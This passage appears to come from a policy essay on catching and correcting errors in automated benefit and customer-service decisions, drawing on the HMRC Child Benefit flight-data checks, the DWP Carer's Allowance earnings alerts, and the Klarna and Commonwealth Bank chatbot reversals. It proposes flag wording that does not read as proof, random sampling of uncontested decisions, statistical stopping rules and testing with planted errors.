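| What the customer knows | The second notice is probably a duplicate, and staff will decide about the £40. Nobody has promised a refund. |
| Who owns the case, and by when | A named refunds officer, who accepted it on 17 June and must decide by 24 June. After that it passes to her manager. |
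| Evidence | Both notices, the mailing log and the ledger as they stood before the agent changed anything. |

The deadline falls before the next deduction so that someone will notice a failed hold before the man loses more money. The third row gives the officer a way to prove the agent wrong. Without it, she may look only for evidence that supports the suspicion.

The man should get a copy. Sayce found that carers who deal with the benefits office by post or phone have no record of what they told it, so they can't prove later that they reported a change.

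### Wording a flag so that nobody takes it as proof

People who receive a flag often see only a few words of it. Dutch debt collectors, for example, took a tick beside "1x1" to mean proven fraud. The words should therefore describe what the data show without drawing a conclusion.

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, expanded a 2024 pilot that used flight data to find parents who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. It suspended each flagged claim at once and asked the parent to prove that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that the data recorded intended journeys, including cancelled trips. Other parents had flown out and returned by ferry, or had flown from Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland. HMRC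 knew that the data could not prove where someone lived. According to its chief executive, Marks (2026), about 14,400 of the 23,700 parents whose cases it had closed by late July were eligible.

| Flag that staff may take as proof | Flag that asks for a check |
|---|---|
| Left the UK | Booked on a flight out on 3 March; no return flight found. May have cancelled, or returned by sea, rail or land. |
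| Overpaid | Employer reported pay above the limit in May. Work expenses or averaging may bring it below. Not yet checked. |
| Suspected fraud | Claimant reported 10 hours' work a week; employer reported 20. Nobody has asked her why. |

A flag should also show how often flags of its kind are right. In 2022–23 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Carer's Allowance, investigated 50,000 alerts about carers' earnings and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 (25%). A caseworker who knows this has less reason to assume that a carer has broken the rules, but may also be tempted to skim the case, so the flag should identify the document that would settle the question. It should also list what staff may not yet do, such as stop a payment.

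DWP's statistics count some overpayments as fraud where the claimant should have known that their benefit would be affected, even if nobody has proved intent. On that definition, fraud accounted for £100 million of the £160 million overpaid in Carer's Allowance. Sayce objected that the rules on earnings were too unclear for many carers to know what they had to report.

### Carer's Allowance alerts that nobody opened

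Since April 2025, carers have been able to earn up to £196 a week after tax and expenses and still receive Carer's Allowance. Anyone who earns a penny more loses the whole allowance for that week, £83.30 at 2025–26 rates. If DWP keeps paying, the carer's debt can grow by more than £4,300 a year.

Since autumn 2018 a system has alerted DWP when tax data show a carer's pay above the limit. From 2020–21 to 2023–24, staff processed only about half of these alerts. DWP had funded only enough staff for half because that was enough to meet the savings target in the system's business case. Software deleted an alert if nobody opened it within 187 days, but a new alert about the same carer restarted the count, and one alert stayed in the queue for more than five years.

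When a caseworker did open an alert, she checked the carer's earnings as far back as 2019. In 2023–24 more than 1,000 carers learned that they owed between £5,001 and £10,000, and 339 learned that they owed over £10,000. These figures include debts with other causes.

In DWP's defence, investigating more alerts would have meant moving staff from other work, according to an earlier National Audit Office report. DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, also told MPs that earnings-related overpayments had fallen from 2.1% in 2020 to 1.3% in the latest figures (Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Handling half of the alerts might have been reasonable if they were the most important half, but the software ranked alerts by their type and by how often the carer was paid, and ignored how far the pay exceeded the limit. When DWP processed 76% of alerts in 2024–25, the share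 that revealed an overpayment stayed about the same, which suggests that the ranking had done little to put the right cases first.

DWP could also have told carers about the alerts. In a 2024 trial it sent over 3,500 text messages, received nearly 2,000 replies and identified about 2,500 overpayments. It considered the trial too labour-intensive but has continued to test text alerts. It now has funding to process every alert, and Schofield said in January 2026 that staff could do so within days.

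Faster processing would have kept debts smaller, but some would still have been wrong. From April 2015 to September 2025, DWP's guidance wrongly restricted when staff could average irregular earnings, so a caseworker who opened an alert on the day it arrived could still have found an overpayment where legally there was none.

In terms of the escalation formula, an unread alert has an m of 1, because every error survives it. The service therefore needs to report failures of the route as well as errors in decisions:

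- handovers that nobody accepted by the deadline
- alerts about to expire unread
- holds that did not stop a deduction or a collection call
- cases that came back to the team that had sent them

These reports should go to the system owner, with a copy to someone outside the team that runs the queue. DWP planned to keep unopened alerts for 365 days instead of 187, but this only postpones their deletion. An alert due for deletion within a week should go to a manager, who must either assign it or record why nobody will look at it.

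### When companies cut the staff behind the bot

Private companies can also keep errors from reaching someone who can fix them by removing the staff who would do so. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, resolving them in under two minutes on average. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began a pilot with human agents who work from home. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that customers must know there will always be a human if they want one.

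The reversal was only partial. Customer Experience Dive reports that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries and that Klarna had seen 25% fewer repeat issues since launching it. Fewer repeats may mean that the bot solved more problems the first time, or that some customers gave up.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more fully. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, but it later told Information Age that the decision had been wrong. The bank had insisted that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that calls had risen and that managers had used overtime and put team leaders on the phones. If those team leaders also approve fixes, customers with an error may wait longer for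 a correction even after they reach someone.

These two cases are evidence of lower quality and too few staff, not of customers being unable to get past a bot. To measure that, a company has to count how many customers ask for a person, how many reach one, and how often that person can change the account. Response times and call volumes don't measure this.

### Why correcting complaints leaves most errors in place

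Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong. If 15% of the people who received wrong decisions complain and staff correct all 60 cases, 340 errors remain. The error rate falls only from 4% to 3.4%.

Complaints can also stay flat while errors increase. HMRC saw no rise in complaints about Child Benefit in the autumn of 2025, even as it suspended payments to thousands of eligible families. Calls were a better signal, rising from 4% of open cases in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later, and HMRC opened about 14,600 more enquiries after that. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people compensation, £3,200 in total. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a sign of how claimants had fared, but exhausted parents who have just got their benefit back may not want to start another claim.

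To find the other 340 errors, staff should regularly take a random sample of uncontested decisions and decide them again. If only people with wrong decisions complain, a sample of 300 would contain about ten errors. If seven of those came from the loose name match that produced the €1,140 debt, the same fault would account for roughly 240 of the 340. The system owner could find these by listing every debt where the names matched but the tax numbers did not.

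DWP's annual fraud and error survey revealed a large error in state pensions. Some people who had received Child Benefit, mostly before 2000, lacked the pension credits that should have come with it. DWP at first estimated that up to 210,000 people might be affected. HMRC wrote to 370,000 people, some of whom thought the letter was a scam. When MPs questioned Schofield in January 2026, DWP had identified underpayments to only 12,379 of them, totalling £104 million, or about £8,400 each.

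An agency should therefore correct cases from its own records where it can, instead of inviting people to apply. DWP is doing this for most of the carers affected by its faulty guidance. It first reworked just under 1,000 cases under the correct rules and estimated from them that 26,000 people were affected. On 13 April 2026 it began to reassess more than 200,000 cases, with £75 million in funding over three years (UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026)).

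For some older cases, DWP has already deleted the data under privacy rules, so carers will have to fill in an online form. An agency that suspects a fault should suspend routine deletion of the records it would need to repair the damage.

Carers also need to know when to expect an answer. *Carer's Allowance* (Milne and Timms, 2026), a minister's reply from October 2026, says that most need take no action and that DWP will contact them if it needs more information, but it gives no date. The last question in the handover record, who must decide and by when, also applies when there are 200,000 cases.

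#### An owner who has to answer

HMRC had no single senior official in charge of the Child Benefit exercise. Its internal auditors found that staff at too low a level had decided to drop an initial check of payroll records. In the pilot, that check had removed 12% of the flagged parents because they had jobs in Britain. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff but had to use temporary workers, who could not do the check.

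DWP has since named one official to lead its work on Carer's Allowance. That helps only if the official has to respond to reports of errors. When an error is reported as repeated, the official in charge should have five working days to fix it, pause the process or give written reasons for continuing. An auditor should see those reasons. In Robodebt, Australian officials followed tribunal rulings in individual cases but kept averaging income in the rest. Such a rule would have required them to explain why.

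### A rule for stopping the process

The owner needs to know in advance how many errors are too many, because by the time they appear there will be pressure to carry on. Suppose tests before launch found that 2% of decisions were wrong. Each week, staff re-decide a random sample of 100. One week they find nine errors. If the true rate were still 2%, the probability of nine or more would be:

P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to 8) C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00019

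Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 samples. The process has almost certainly got worse, so the owner should pause it that day.

But nine is too high to use as the limit. The table shows what happens if the agency stops the process at a lower number, and how quickly each limit would reveal a rise in the error rate from 2% to 8%.

| Stop at | False stops if the rate is still 2% | Chance of stopping in the first week if the rate is 8% |
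|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 2 or 3 a year | 91% |
| 7 errors | One in about 5 years | 70% |
| 9 errors | One in about 100 years | 41% |

A sensible rule is for staff to check another 100 decisions within two days if they find five or six errors in a sample, and to stop the process if either sample has seven or more. Restarting it requires a second signature and a new sample with errors back within the expected range.

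The process should also stop, without waiting for a count of errors, after a single grave error that could recur, such as cutting off the power to a home with a ventilator, or when there is credible legal doubt about the rule. Reviewers checking a sample of decisions can't detect an unlawful rule if they apply it too. If DWP had sampled Carer's Allowance decisions in 2024, reviewers who followed its guidance would have passed the wrong ones as correct. Legal advice is then the only warning, and the Australian employment department kept cancelling payments for almost ten months after receiving such advice.

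#### Which cases to count

The sample must consist of cases chosen at the start and followed to the end. Only 8% of the Child Benefit cases HMRC had closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible, but by the following July the figure was 39%. It rose because eligible parents had sent their evidence or phoned within weeks, while most of the ineligible cases closed in January and February. Judged by the cases closed by November, the flight data would have seemed almost worthless.

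HMRC could have avoided this by picking 100 of its August enquiries at random and counting how many of the parents proved eligible. Because the count can only rise, HMRC could have stopped as soon as the count passed the limit, without waiting for the slow cases. On the National Audit Office's like-for-like comparison, 46% of the parents investigated in the pilot were eligible or had British jobs, compared with 59% in the rollout. If the expected count were 46 in a random sample of 100, a count of 59 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

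The comparison is imperfect because HMRC later allowed parents to confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible parents through. But a sample from August would at least have given HMRC a reason to delay the expansion in mid-September, when it went from opening a few hundred new enquiries a week to several thousand.

### What a stop costs

Stopping a process that turns out to be working properly costs little when the process only takes money from people. An agency that issues 1,000 debts a week, each for £600, delays collecting £600,000 by pausing for a week, which costs it about £460 in interest at 4%. Checking the cases will cost more than that in staff time. If the error rate had risen to 9%, the agency would have issued 90 false debts by continuing for another week.

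Long stops cost much more. HMRC opened no new Child Benefit enquiries of this kind from early November 2025 until March 2026. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million rather than the £128 million it had assumed for the year, because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. Some of the missing savings are only delayed, but Marks now expects the exercise to save less than the original estimate of £350 million over five years. A stopping rule should therefore come with people ready to find the cause of the errors, because without them a pause that could take two days may last four months.

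The owner also has to decide which parts of the process to stop. If a few benefit payments are wrong, halting the software that makes them would leave most people without money they are owed. The agency should instead stop new reductions and suspensions, and keep paying each person the last amount that staff checked. Staff can decide new claims by hand, starting with people who have no other income.

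Continuing to pay also carries a risk. In Carer's Allowance, a carer can owe more than £2,200 if a correct alert goes unopened for the 187 days until it expires. The agency should bear the cost of overpayments that build up after it receives the alert, at least where the carer has hidden nothing. This would cost public money but give the agency a reason to open its alerts.

According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC argued in an internal document that stopping payments first would protect public funds and prompt people to get in touch. Waiting would have cost little. Four more weeks of payments to the 9,300 ineligible families would cost about £1.7 million if each had two children, at the 2026–27 rate of £44.95 a week. That is under 3% of the £60 million saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. On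 the same assumption, the 14,400 eligible families would have kept about £2.6 million. Since March 2026, HMRC has given parents a month to reply before it suspends payments.

### Tests before and after launch

Before launch, the agency should create test accounts with known errors and see what happens to them. Forty would be a reasonable start: ten with the wrong person's data, ten with a misapplied rule, ten with a duplicated action and ten with a false promise. The tests have to use the real phone line, forms and debt collector's system, because a hold that works in one system may have no effect in another. HMRC did not test the 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, that it sent to parents who had travelled to most European countries. Trying it on a few readers would probably have revealed the problem before the letter reached thousands of parents.

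Testers should then pose as customers. One should have proof of the error ready, another should be upset and unable to name the rule that went wrong, and a third should ask a chatbot for a person without using the word "complaint". Some testers should be deaf, or speak little English. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when, and managers should not use the results to punish individuals.

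Each test gives three measurements:

- **Time to hold** runs from the first contact until deductions, reminders and collection calls have really stopped.
- **Time to correction** runs until the record is right and any money is back in the person's account.
- **Share fixed by the first person reached** counts only errors corrected without a transfer, a callback or a second call.

The agency should report the time taken for the slowest tenth of corrections as well as the median. If half of the 40 corrections take two days but four take more than two months, the median doesn't reflect the delays faced by the people most likely to miss their rent. Small tests also give imprecise results. If the first person fixes 14 of 20 planted errors, the true share of errors they would fix could easily be anywhere from half to 85%.

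After launch, the agency should take the same measurements on real cases. HMRC tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it saved, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible parents waited on average for their payments to resume. Satisfaction surveys cannot replace these measurements. In 2023–24, 92% of Carer's Allowance customers surveyed after recent contact were satisfied with the service, while 136,730 people had outstanding debts from overpayments of the benefit.

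HMRC was more careful when it restarted. It opened 50 enquiries a week at first, had staff check the quality of every case and phoned parents afterwards. It doubled the weekly number in late April and had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. Almost half of the 650 or so cases it had closed by then were ineligible. It was too early to tell whether this was an improvement on the 39% in the first rollout, because about 3,450 cases were still open and the first rollout's early closures had been a poor guide to its final result.
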